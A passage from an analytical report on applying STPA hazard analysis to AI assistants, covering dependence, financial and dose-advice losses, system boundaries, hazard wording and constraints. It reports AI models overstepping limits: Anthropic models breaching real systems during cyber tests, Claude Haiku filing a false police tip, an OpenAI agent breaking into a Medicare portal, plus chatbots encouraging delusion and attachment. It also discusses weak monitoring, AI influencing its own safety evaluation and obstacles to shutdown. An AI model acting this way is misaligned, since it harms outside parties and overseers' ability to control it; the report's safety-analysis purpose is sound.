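Clinical staging models offer another way to set a threshold. In the psychosis model used by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, the risk of developing the full condition rises from 11% with moderate early symptoms to 28% with severe ones. A loss statement could count a move between these stages as a loss, so analysts could record one before a breakdown. Assigning a person to a stage still requires a clinical assessment, which a chat log cannot replace.

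### Evidence on dependence and delusion

The most widely cited figure on attachment comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in any one week, and 0.03% of all messages, showed signs of what may be heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people.

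The estimate counts signs in conversations, and OpenAI warns that it may change materially as its methods improve. To catch enough of these rare cases, OpenAI has to accept some false positives, and even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. If 0.1% of users were truly attached, and the system flagged all of them plus 0.05% of everyone else, it would report roughly 0.15%, and a third of the flagged users would be false positives. The system would also miss attachment that users never express. OpenAI has not published error rates that would let others correct the estimate.

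The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the figure as evidence on "pathological emotional dependence", which involves craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission and persistent negative feelings. The figure measures potentially heightened attachment, which is less severe. Because it is a weekly percentage, it also cannot show whether the same people stay attached for months, which a loss statement with a three-month period would require.

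Users' own accounts give a better idea of what the loss consists of. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums about the dangers of AI and addiction to chatbots. Difficulty with self-regulation, including dependency, relapse and attempts to recover, was the most common of the five kinds of experience they identified. People join these forums because they are worried or already struggling, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common such problems are. However, they suggest that users would recognise "the user has tried to stop and cannot" as a threshold.

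OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 people by Platformer's calculation. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT. To find out how many, researchers would need to compare ChatGPT users with similar people who do not use it.

The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* describes research by OpenAI and MIT that analyzed more than 4,000 survey responses and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. It is unclear whether using it made them lonelier or whether they used it because they were lonely. The wider evidence on companion chatbots is mixed, and some studies cited in the report on AI safety find that chatbots reduce loneliness. Dependence would remain on the list of losses even if chatbots helped users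 on average, because a benefit to one user does not compensate another who has lost a friendship.

### Money that an agent spends and money lost on advice

An agent can lose someone money by making a purchase or transfer. Whether the transaction counts as a loss depends on what the person authorised. Suppose a user asks for running shoes under $150, and the agent buys a $140 pair in the wrong size from a shop that refuses returns. The agent stayed within the price limit but did not buy what the user wanted.

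Payment records may not settle whether a customer approved an agent's purchase. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records that can show what information each participant received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) says these records do not help a customer whose agent buys something they did not approve.

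Who bears the loss depends partly on contracts and law. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank has told customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money. A bank that refunded the same purchase would bear the cost itself or try to recover it from the shop. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky. Analysts should therefore record the account holder's loss separately from the bank's and not assume that a refund will cancel it.

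*Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams* (Revell, 2026) reports that a group of global banks has warned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and expose card details. Banks have an interest in who pays for fraud, and neither their warning nor the arguments over liability show how often agents lose people money. For now, the case for listing this loss rests on how easily it could happen, which is enough for STPA.

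Advice causes a loss when the user believes it and acts on it, and measuring that loss requires a point of comparison. If a user moves savings into a fund on an assistant's recommendation and the fund falls by 20%, the advice may still have been sound. But if the assistant had said that the fund could not lose value, the user risked money because of a false statement. The loss is then the difference between what the user has now and what they would probably have had with an accurate answer. The period also matters, because a fund may recover within a year but too late for someone who needed the money for next month's rent.

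Victims' losses are even harder to count when a scammer uses an assistant. Mengesha and colleagues tried to determine whether deepfake scams were becoming more harmful, but had to leave the question unclassified because attackers do not disclose what they are doing and failed attempts go unreported.

### How the definition drives the count

Mengesha and colleagues also show how much a count can change with the definition. They looked at conversations in which people in the United States sought support about suicide or self-harm, and asked how many of these each year included the AI encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

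The researchers first searched two public databases that collect news reports of AI incidents. For 2025, the AI Incident Database had 12 full matches. Six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite stories about wider patterns. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) database had 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, three individual cases remained.

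They then estimated the number of conversations directly:

| What they counted for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| Full matches in the AI Incident Database | 12 |
| Individual cases among those matches | 6 |
| Full matches in the OECD database | 77 |
| Individual cases after removing duplicates and composites | 3 |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | About 4 million |

None of these numbers can be used without qualification. News databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English, so they will miss most gradual harm. The estimate of 4 million undesired responses could be much too high, because it relies on OpenAI's error rates for its models in difficult test conversations, which OpenAI says do not represent average use.

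The estimate also counts what the assistant did, which in STPA is closer to a hazard than a loss, since some of these users will have come to no harm. Counting losses would require knowing how many people injured themselves or became more suicidal, and no public source gives that number.

Even the trend depends on whether the measure is a total or a rate. The estimated number of undesired responses rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The rate of undesired responses therefore fell from 60% to about a third, and a developer could truthfully report that its assistant had become safer per conversation.

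### Saying that the assistant contributed

Because STPA works from worst cases, analysts can list a loss without proving that an assistant has already caused it. The loss statement should not mention the assistant. "A user has a psychotic episode" is better than "AI-induced psychosis" because the handbook advises against including causes in loss statements. Analysts can instead explain how the assistant might be involved when they link the loss to a hazard.

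Attribution matters when analysts use real incidents to check their list. To argue reasonably that the assistant contributed to a harm, they have to show that its behaviour came before the harm and that it supplied something specific, such as a method of self-harm or agreement with a delusion. They also need some reason to think the harm would otherwise have been less likely or less severe.

This last requirement can be much harder to apply in some cases than in others. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, quotes one user who was disappointed that a companion no longer sent messages, flowers and poems. The user named this change in behaviour as the reason, so its contribution is fairly clear even though the harm looks mild. Another user felt sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". That loneliness may have come before the AI, which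 could have deepened it, relieved it or merely made it more noticeable.

The evidence is harder to interpret for the most serious harms. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected 18 reported cases of severe outcomes, including suicide and psychosis, and write that chatbots "demonstrably contributed" to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health issue. These positions are compatible because a transcript can show a chatbot encouraging one person's delusion, but only systematic studies could show whether chatbots make psychosis more common.

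The monitoring question from Mengesha and colleagues treats an omission, failing to discourage self-harm, in the same way as encouraging it. That is defensible for a product that people turn to in a crisis, but it assumes that the assistant had a duty to intervene. Analysts who accept that duty should still record the two separately, because a developer might prevent encouragement by stopping a certain kind of reply, whereas preventing an omission requires the assistant to recognise that someone is in danger.

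## Drawing the system boundary around an assistant

Analysts can't define hazards until they have decided what the system includes, and Leveson and Thomas base that decision on what the designers can control. Rismani and colleagues give the example of a roof repair company, which can put a safety fence on the roof it is repairing but not on the house next door.

An assistant has no clear system boundary, because a company controls some parts of the system much more firmly than others. For example, the company can switch off a tool but can only influence what a user believes.

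### Four boundaries for one assistant

Suppose a parent asks an assistant how much of a medicine to give a child. The loss to prevent is the child becoming ill from a wrong dose, wherever the analysts draw the boundary. But the hazards depend on the boundary, because each hazard statement has the system as its subject.

| What is inside | A hazard analysts could state | Who could act on it | What falls outside |
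|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | The model generates a dose that is wrong for the weight in the request | The team that trains the model | Filters, memory, tools and the parent |
| The product, with its filters, memory and tools | The assistant shows a dose that is wrong for this child | The teams that build and run the product | What the parent believes and does |
| The product and its user | The parent relies on a dose that nobody has checked | The product teams and the parent | The managers who decide what to release |
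| The developer's whole organisation | The company releases an update without testing its answers about doses | Managers, testers and incident staff, as well as the product teams | The parent, and other companies' products built on the model |

A boundary around the model suits a developer that sells access to it and has little say in what customers build. But it fits the rule about control poorly. The people Rismani and colleagues consulted had limited insight into what their models had learned and limited control over it. They could choose the data and training method, but these shape what a model learns only indirectly.

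This boundary also excludes hazards that arise from interactions between the model and the rest of the product. Suppose the assistant's memory holds the weight of the child's older sister instead of the child's own. The model could correctly calculate a dose for that weight, and the parent would still see the wrong dose for the child.

Analysts who draw the boundary around the product can state that hazard, and engineers can prevent it in several ways. The assistant could ask which child the medicine is for, or a filter could hold back any dose that doesn't match a confirmed weight. Analysts can weigh the legitimate questions a strict filter blocks against the wrong doses a lax one lets through, because both errors are states of the product. The product is a sensible place to start for a consumer assistant.

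Carlucci and colleagues drew the system boundary for their coding agents around the developer's whole organisation. These agents may be able to change the company's code, infrastructure and even their own training. One hazard they list is that safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. Analysts looking only at the model could not state this hazard, because it depends on the company's decisions about safeguards.

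The wider boundary also let them ask who holds each power. In the published material on a typical developer's safety arrangements, they found a named authority for expanding a deployment but none for contracting it, and no named owner for pausing the AI or reporting incidents. Companies may have such people without disclosing it. The gap would matter to the parent if a new version began giving bad doses and nobody had clear authority to withdraw it.

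Analysing a whole organisation means leaving out detail. Carlucci and colleagues kept their model abstract because a full account of monitoring, code review and access control would have been too dense to use. Analysts at that level would probably never notice the sister's weight. The organisation's boundary also excludes the parent, who is inside the smaller boundary around product and user.

### Linking several boundaries

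PHASE, the guideline by Rismani and colleagues, lets analysts define as many system boundaries as they need. Each of its three case studies uses three boundaries, covering stages such as collecting data, developing the model and using the result. The stages differ between case studies depending on who has control. The insulin system, for example, has a separate boundary for operation because an algorithm adjusts the dose at that stage without a person deciding.

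Control actions and feedback connect the boundaries, so a hazard in one can lead to a loss in another. In the sepsis case, one hazard during development is that the team creates a model that does not meet performance requirements, and the resulting loss could be the death of a baby on a hospital ward. Drawing these links can also show where one is missing. Rismani and colleagues found that teams developing models often use datasets that another group collected earlier, with no feedback between the two groups. If the developers found a fault in the data, the people who could correct it might never hear about it.

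The text-to-image case shows how much the wording of a boundary matters. An obvious choice for the last stage was "use of the demo", where the demo is the public platform on which people generate images. This wording is too vague if the hazard is the spread of false or harmful content. People can use such a platform for almost anything, and the wording does not specify who is doing what, or even whether publishing an image counts as use. Analysts therefore cannot tell whether anyone inside the boundary could prevent the hazard.

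Rismani and colleagues narrowed the boundary to generating and publishing one output, such as a storyboard for a video. This let them identify three points of control: the prompt someone enters, the filters that screen prompts and images, and the decision to publish. The platform's developers set the filters. The artist using the platform writes the prompt and usually decides whether to publish, so narrowing the boundary brought the user into the system.

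The boundary around an assistant might take in a single task, such as drafting and sending one email, or one exchange in which a user asks about a dose and acts on the answer. This works when a single output can cause the loss, but it works badly for emotional dependence, which builds up over months. For that loss, the boundary should take in a user's conversations over the whole period given in the loss statement.

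Each extra boundary also adds work. The three case studies needed nine control diagrams, and an assistant has far more kinds of output than a storyboarding tool. Analysts can reduce this work by limiting which uses they cover, but that is a separate decision with its own drawbacks.

### Whether the user belongs inside

Some analysts include the user in the system from the start. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, apply STPA to software that analyses a patient's medical data and suggests a diagnosis to a clinician. Their first hazard is that the clinician relies too heavily on the software, and their second is that the clinician is biased against algorithms. Both are states of the clinician, so they can be system hazards only if the clinician is part of the system.

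This is reasonable in a hospital. Clinicians are trained professionals, and according to Hagiwara and colleagues, current regulations require them to verify the software's diagnoses before telling patients. Their employer can also teach them about the software's weaknesses and review their decisions.

Even so, inverting the first hazard gives a weak constraint. "Clinician must not rely too heavily on CADx system", where CADx is the diagnosis software, leaves open how much reliance is too much. The study also excludes poor data and algorithm failures, because its subject is the interaction between clinician and software. If bad training data caused the software to miss a type of tumour, the study's list of hazards would cover the clinician's reliance on the result but not the bad data. A hospital that used this analysis alone could blame clinicians for errors that the developer was better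 placed to prevent.

For a public assistant, the same approach would give the constraint "the parent must not rely too heavily on the assistant", which nobody can enforce because nobody selects, trains or supervises the parent.

The parent could arguably be included in the system anyway. Leveson and Thomas write that incentives can partially control human behaviour. A company can influence its users through default settings, warnings and requests for confirmation, whereas engineers at a nuclear plant cannot influence the wind.

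But the company exerts this influence through the product, so analysts can put the parent outside the system boundary and define the hazard in terms of the product: the assistant presents a dose without giving the parent a practical way to check it. The company is then responsible for the constraint, and can make the assistant ask for the child's weight and give the source of the dose. Hagiwara and colleagues do something similar when they turn their findings into guidelines for the software's interface, which combines several methods of explaining a diagnosis. If the explanations disagree, the clinician has a reason to look again.

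Putting the user outside the system boundary also makes the analysis stricter, because analysts then have to plan for the worst case, a parent who believes every answer. If the parent were inside the boundary, analysts could write "the parent must check the dose" and consider the hazard dealt with.

An assistant designed for the most trusting user may refuse or hedge too often, and parents who would have checked the dose anyway then get less help. Analysts can weigh this drawback if they have listed a user not getting legitimate help as a loss.

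Whether users belong inside the system boundary can differ between two products that use the same model. A company that gives an assistant to its own staff can train them, restrict who has access and check their work, so it has good reason to put them inside the boundary, although it would leave members of the public outside.

### When several companies share control

The company that offers an assistant may not have built the model or tools it uses. For example, a pharmacy chain's assistant might use one company's model and look up doses in another company's database. The database provider might correct a dose while the pharmacy is still using last week's copy, and the model might answer without giving the date of the information. The hazard is that the assistant presents an outdated dose as current.

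Any of the three companies could have prevented this, but each could argue that its own part worked as specified. If each company analyses only its own product, all three may miss the hazard.

The companies can instead link their boundaries and divide responsibility for meeting the constraint. The database provider must announce corrections, the pharmacy must update its copy promptly, and the model's developer must ensure that the model can report how old its information is. Someone still has to check that these measures are enough together. The pharmacy is the best candidate because it chose the parts and can withdraw the assistant, but it knows least about the model and relies on the developer to report changes.

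Requirements can easily get lost in such arrangements. Rismani and colleagues identify poor coordination as one of three main types of unsafe control action in their case studies, and give the example of developers who receive incomplete or incorrect safety requirements. A small deployer may also have too little bargaining power to get the information it needs. Making the deployer solely responsible for the hazard would then achieve little, so the developer should also keep it on its list.

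Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in 2026 several Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The hazard, a test environment with a route to other people's systems, spanned both organisations.

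Better information might not have been enough to stop the model from taking offensive actions. Anthropic modified the record of one test to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and the model still took them. This makes it more important to isolate the test environment, a control that is left out when the system boundary is drawn around the model alone.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. If that is right, analysts who looked only at ordinary use would have had little reason to list this hazard.

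### Hazards that arise before release

Two further incidents from 2026 show that an assistant can put outsiders at risk before the public can use it. An analysis that begins at public release, when the most people could be harmed, would miss this earlier exposure.

During a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a made-up tip suggesting that it might have information about a case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the test's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

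Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police said in a statement that such cases involve grieving families and investigators. A more convincing tip could have wasted the investigators' time or given a family false hope.

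The hazard occurred, but the spam marking, which Anthropic did not control, apparently prevented the loss. The worst case to plan for is therefore an investigator who reads such a tip and acts on it.

The false tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed together, and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes their real-world impact as minimal. Some involved websites run by US federal, state or local government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Analysts could consider this change only if their system boundary included testing, because it concerns how the company runs its tests.

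The other incident occurred on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information, or that it had deleted anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages released in parliament.

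The incident most directly affected staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, who had to investigate and secure the portal. It may also have damaged public trust. The prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and its handling of it.

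The agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. An analysis of the public product would have included those safeguards in the system, so its conclusions would not have applied to this agent. Analysts could reasonably object that an internal research agent is not the public assistant and needs its own analysis. That would work if someone in the company were responsible for doing it. Otherwise, the boundary around the assistant should extend to training and testing.

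The organisational boundary that Carlucci and colleagues chose would include both incidents. But the losses they list are the developer's, so the analysts would also need to list what the police, the families and Services Australia stood to lose. One hazard could then be that a model in training or testing can act on outsiders' systems without their permission.

If the company fails to prevent this, a further constraint would require it to detect the action and tell whoever runs the affected system. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened. It did not notify Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI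 did not control how often the agency checked that inbox, so the constraint should require the company to keep trying until someone confirms receiving the warning.

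## Writing hazards for a system that mostly produces text

Once analysts have drawn the boundary, they can describe the system states they want to prevent. Leveson and Thomas give each hazard three parts: the system, an unsafe condition and a link to the losses it could cause. In "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight", the aircraft is the system and the violation is the unsafe condition. The numbers of the relevant losses follow in brackets. For the parent who asks about a medicine, the hazard could be "the assistant shows a dose that is wrong for this child", followed by the number of the loss in which the child becomes ill.

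Leveson and Thomas's form is easy to fill in, but the obvious sentences about an assistant tend to fail their tests for what goes into it.

### Testing the obvious wordings

A hazard must be a state of the whole system that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be a state that designers never want, so it cannot be one the system needs in normal operation. Leveson and Thomas also rule out hazard descriptions that include component-level causes or words such as "unsafe", "unintended" and "accidental".

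Many people would start with "the model hallucinates", meaning that it produces plausible but false statements. Like "brake failure", this phrase names a component and describes a cause. An analysis that listed only hallucination would miss the wrong dose that came from having the older sister's weight in memory, as well as an accurate summary of a web page that was itself wrong.

Leveson and Thomas make a similar point about an aircraft that flies into the ground while under control. Analysts who look only for technical failures can miss this hazard because nothing on the aircraft has failed. Language models that draft hazards can make the same mistake, as MIT's *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024) shows with a list of failed satellite parts. For an assistant, "The assistant presents a false statement as fact" is a better entry because it covers every cause and leaves the later steps to find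 them.

"The assistant gives harmful advice" refers to the whole system, but "harmful" has the same problem as "unsafe". A hazard should specify which advice is harmful, and this one leaves the reader to decide. A more useful entry is "the assistant recommends a medicine that conflicts with a condition the user has mentioned". It is much narrower, so analysts will need several entries to replace the original, but writing them forces the team to work out which kinds of advice it was worried about.

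Other tempting entries fail for different reasons:

| Tempting wording | Why it fails | A better hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The user trusts the assistant too much | The user is in the environment | The assistant gives an uncertain answer with no sign that it is uncertain |
| A user loses money to a scam | This is a loss | The assistant writes a payment request in the name of a company the user does not represent |
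| The assistant accidentally reveals personal data | "Accidentally" leaves out deliberate disclosure | The assistant reveals personal information to someone the person concerned would not have told |
| The assistant answers questions about medicines | A useful assistant has to do this | The assistant gives a dose without the information that the dose depends on |

A hazard can also be something the system fails to do. Leveson and Thomas list as hazards a satellite that cannot collect scientific data and a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission. Analysts can therefore write the hazard "the assistant gives no emergency instructions to a user who has described an overdose" and link it to the loss "a person goes without help they needed".

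### Almost any answer can lead to a loss

The worst-case test excludes a lot at a chemical plant, where a release of toxic gas counts as a hazard but a full car park does not. It excludes very little for an assistant that anyone can use. Correct bus times could help a violent man find a former partner. An accurate recipe could reach someone with an undiagnosed allergy to one of the ingredients. Stating the maximum safe dose of a painkiller protects most people who ask for it, but also shows roughly where the danger begins. All of these answers are true, and most people who ask for them have good reasons.

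Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem with "aircraft in flight". Flight could arguably lead to a loss in a worst-case environment, but nobody lists it as a hazard because an aircraft that never flew would be pointless. "The assistant answers questions about medicines" is excluded as a hazard for the same reason.

That removes the broad categories, but it does not separate good answers from bad ones within a category. In aviation, hazards can be defined by distance, because instruments can measure whether two aircraft in flight are too close. With the painkiller, the same answer, word for word, may protect one reader and endanger another. If the two conversations are also identical, the only difference is in the readers, who are outside the system, so no wording of the hazard can separate the cases. The developer then has to either accept the risk or withhold the answer from everyone.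 If the conversations differ, however, the developer can state the difference in the hazard.

The worst case is harder to ignore when an assistant has a billion users, because somebody whose situation is close to it is probably using the assistant today. At a power plant, the worst case is a planning assumption that may not hold on the day of a release, since the wind may well be blowing away from the town.

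If a condition occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the expected number of occurrences in *N* conversations is *N* × *p*. A one-in-a-million condition should occur about 1,000 times in a billion conversations. OpenAI has reported more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day, so something that happened in one message in a million would have happened about 2,500 times a day.

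Ordinary testing would probably miss it. The expected number of occurrences in 10,000 test conversations is 0.01, and even a million independent tests would have about a 37% chance of missing it. These figures optimistically assume that the tests resemble real use. *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out that deployed models receive more varied inputs than models in testing.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts such rare events by estimating how likely each test query is to produce a given behaviour. It finds that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably with the number of queries, which allows forecasts at up to 1,000 times the query volume tested.

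Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a rare event into a series of more likely ones and multiplied their probabilities. If each step kept the most extreme tenth of the results from the step before, six steps would reach a probability of one in a million. They applied the method to excessively long and repetitive answers, sometimes with as few as 200 evaluations. The probabilities hold only for the artificial set of prompts they constructed, and they say these are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

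Both methods require someone to specify the behaviour first, so neither will reveal a hazard that the analysts never thought of. A low estimate also wouldn't justify dropping a hazard in STPA, where a state counts as a hazard if it can lead to a loss, however rarely it does. Analysts therefore have to narrow the hazards through their wording.

### Narrowing the hazard

One remedy is to add context to the hazard. For example, "the assistant states the maximum dose of a painkiller" becomes "the assistant gives quantities of a medicine to a user who has mentioned wanting to die". The assistant could act on this difference, and testers can write conversations to check whether it does. However, a user who wants to hide a plan will not mention it.

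OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time, so no list of contexts will stay complete. Analysts can state the hazard generally, as in "the assistant gives a quantity that conflicts with what the user has disclosed", and find the particular cases in STPA's third step.

Another remedy is to require foreseeable reliance, meaning that the developer could expect somebody to act on the answer. "The assistant presents a false statement as fact" then becomes "the assistant presents a false statement as fact to someone who could foreseeably act on it and be harmed". The new definition excludes short stories and wrong film release dates but still covers a wrong deadline for appealing against an eviction. It also includes part of the chain from statement to damage in the hazard itself.

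*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) takes a similar approach to systems in which a language model answers from retrieved documents. One of its six hazard scenarios is "Unacceptable quality output goes undetected". In the paper's fictional business case, this is the only scenario rated high for both technical risk and effect on the mission. "Unacceptable" is as vague as "unsafe", but "goes undetected" is useful because testers can check whether users notice the errors. This wording suits an organisation that can decide how its staff review answers. For a public assistant, the hazard should instead describe what the product gives users to help them notice errors.

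de Troya and colleagues divide things up the other way in their analysis of the Dutch welfare tool. They treat too much trust in automation as a hazard and an error by the model as a worst-case condition in the environment. This makes some sense for a city, which can influence how far its caseworkers rely on the tool. The developer of an assistant has more control over the model than over its users, and the same division would let it treat its own model's errors like bad weather.

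The weak point of this remedy is the word "foreseeable". A developer could call an unusual reader unforeseeable, and the people at greatest risk are often unusual. Analysts can guard against this by counting reliance as foreseeable if any recognisable group of users, however small, would act on the answer, such as people prone to delusional thinking.

Analysts have to define some hazards over a series of exchanges because no single reply contains them. One example is "over a month, the assistant repeatedly presents itself as a substitute for the user's friends". The analysts must choose the period and decide how many replies count as "repeatedly". Someone also has to track the conversations for that long, which may mean storing intimate messages that could leak.

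### Detecting behaviour instead of inferring harm

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, try to make this kind of tracking practical. They work at Microsoft, and they argue that a company cannot monitor psychological harm directly because it depends on each user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. They therefore detect eight behaviours of the assistant. Four are claims about itself: that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a body or feels emotions. The other four are:

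- encouraging attachment by presenting the user's company as something the assistant needs
- presenting itself as better than human relationships, or as a substitute for them
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- helping the user to invade someone else's privacy

They chose behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, that annotators can identify reliably and that show up in a single reply. To build a dataset, they ran test conversations designed to provoke these behaviours and collected 47,062 replies. Language models labelled the replies, and one human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

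The best detector works in two stages. A classifier that takes little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model confirms or rejects each one. On a held-out set with human labels, 86% of its detections were correct and it found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.79. Claims of emotion were the hardest to detect, and no detector scored above 0.58 on them.

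This is much like the distinction between hazards and losses. The behaviour is a state of the product, which the company can observe and change, while the harm also depends on who is reading. "I missed you" might amuse one user and deepen another's isolation. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a single detection is not evidence of harm, just as a release from a power plant is not evidence that anyone died.

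The parallel is weaker for the test about normal operation. No plant should release toxic gas, but some users ask an assistant to play a character who has a body and feelings. The researchers excluded role-play requests from their dataset. When they ran the detectors on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, the language model alone flagged 26.7% of replies as claims to have a body, apparently because many contained stage directions. Analysts would need to add context before listing this behaviour as a hazard.

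The study also offers some support for defining hazards over a series of exchanges. In 705 conversations from a dataset about delusions, after a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was about 7.3 times as likely as average to do so too. For claims of emotion, the figure was 3.6. But this doesn't show that the behaviour escalates. Differences in topic alone would make detections cluster, since some conversations are about love and others are about tax.

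The study has no data on what happened to users, so it cannot show which patterns lead to harm or whether suppressing them would prevent any. All eight behaviours are things the assistant does, so the detectors would miss cases where it failed to notice that someone was in danger. A developer could use the detectors to check whether it was meeting a constraint on these behaviours, but not to claim that fewer users were becoming dependent.

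### Two published examples

*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) considers a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages. It defines the loss as "Planning decision based on faulty info" and the hazard as "System returns wrong answer".

The hazard is well formed for this narrow use. It refers to the whole system, and analysts consider its components only later, as possible sources of the wrong answer. "Wrong" also has a clear meaning, as "inaccurate" does for a map, because someone can check the answer against the order.

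The loss is less convincing. A decision based on faulty information harms nobody until someone carries it out, so the loss should be the casualties or the failed operation that might follow. Schulker also identifies 17 unsafe control actions, some of which do not fit the hazard. For example, giving access to unauthorised people needs its own hazard, because those people might well receive correct answers.

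Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazards for coding agents inside an AI company. In slightly simplified form, they are:

1. The AI has more technical permissions than its task requires.
2. AI-generated output enters the company's systems without effective independent verification.
3. Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
4. Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
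5. The AI is working on a problem outside the range for which the company has validated it.
6. The AI acts faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene.
7. The AI influences the criteria, tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate its safety.
8. Technical dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown.

These hazards all describe weak control over the AI rather than the content of what it writes, so they largely avoid the problem of true answers that harm somebody. A company never needs an agent to have surplus permissions, so it can ban them without working out who might be harmed. The entries on permissions and shutdown would apply almost unchanged to an assistant with tools, but they would do little to help the parent asking about a dose.

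Some of the eight hazards come close to "aircraft in flight". In the company that Carlucci and colleagues model, automated filters remove most alerts and people review only tens of cases a week. Human review begins about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, and an agent may have taken many actions by then. Automated filtering and slow oversight are therefore part of the company's normal operation. An analysis may rightly conclude that a company normally operates in a hazardous state, but some filtering has to stay because nobody could read all the monitoring data. Their constraint is better worded than their hazard, because it requires only that people can get the data in a form that automated components have not exclusively filtered. "Overseers cannot get unfiltered monitoring data" would be a more precise hazard.

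Several entries also seem more like causes than states of the whole company. Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. That definition would make a good system-level hazard, and most of the eight could be sub-hazards of it.

### From hazards to constraints

Carlucci and colleagues add a third level to the handbook's two kinds of constraint. For each hazard, the system must prevent it, detect it and return to a safe state, and repair the damage if losses have already occurred. The same levels work for an assistant:

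| Level | Surplus permissions, from Carlucci and colleagues | A dose given without the necessary information |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | The AI must have only the permissions its current task needs | The assistant must not give a dose without the information that the dose depends on |
| Detect and recover | If the AI has surplus permissions, the system must revoke them before the AI uses them | If the assistant gives such a dose, the operator must detect this and correct it before the parent is likely to act |
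| Repair | If the AI has used them and caused losses, the system must undo the changes, including any accounts the AI created | If a child has taken a wrong dose, the operator must direct the parent to medical help and warn others who received the same answer |

The later levels are harder to meet when the output is text. Engineers can restore a changed file, but they cannot restore what a parent believed before reading an answer. A parent who has closed the app may not see the correction until after giving the medicine. Prevention therefore matters more for an assistant, so it is tempting to make the prevention constraint absolute.

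Inverting the hazard "the assistant states something false" gives the constraint "the assistant must never state a falsehood". Current models cannot meet this constraint. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether models get easy questions right every time, on which the best model scored 92.4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that an unreleased Google model had the lowest hallucination rate among models that answered at least 45% of a set of factual questions correctly. The 45% minimum matters because a model that declined every question would never state a falsehood.

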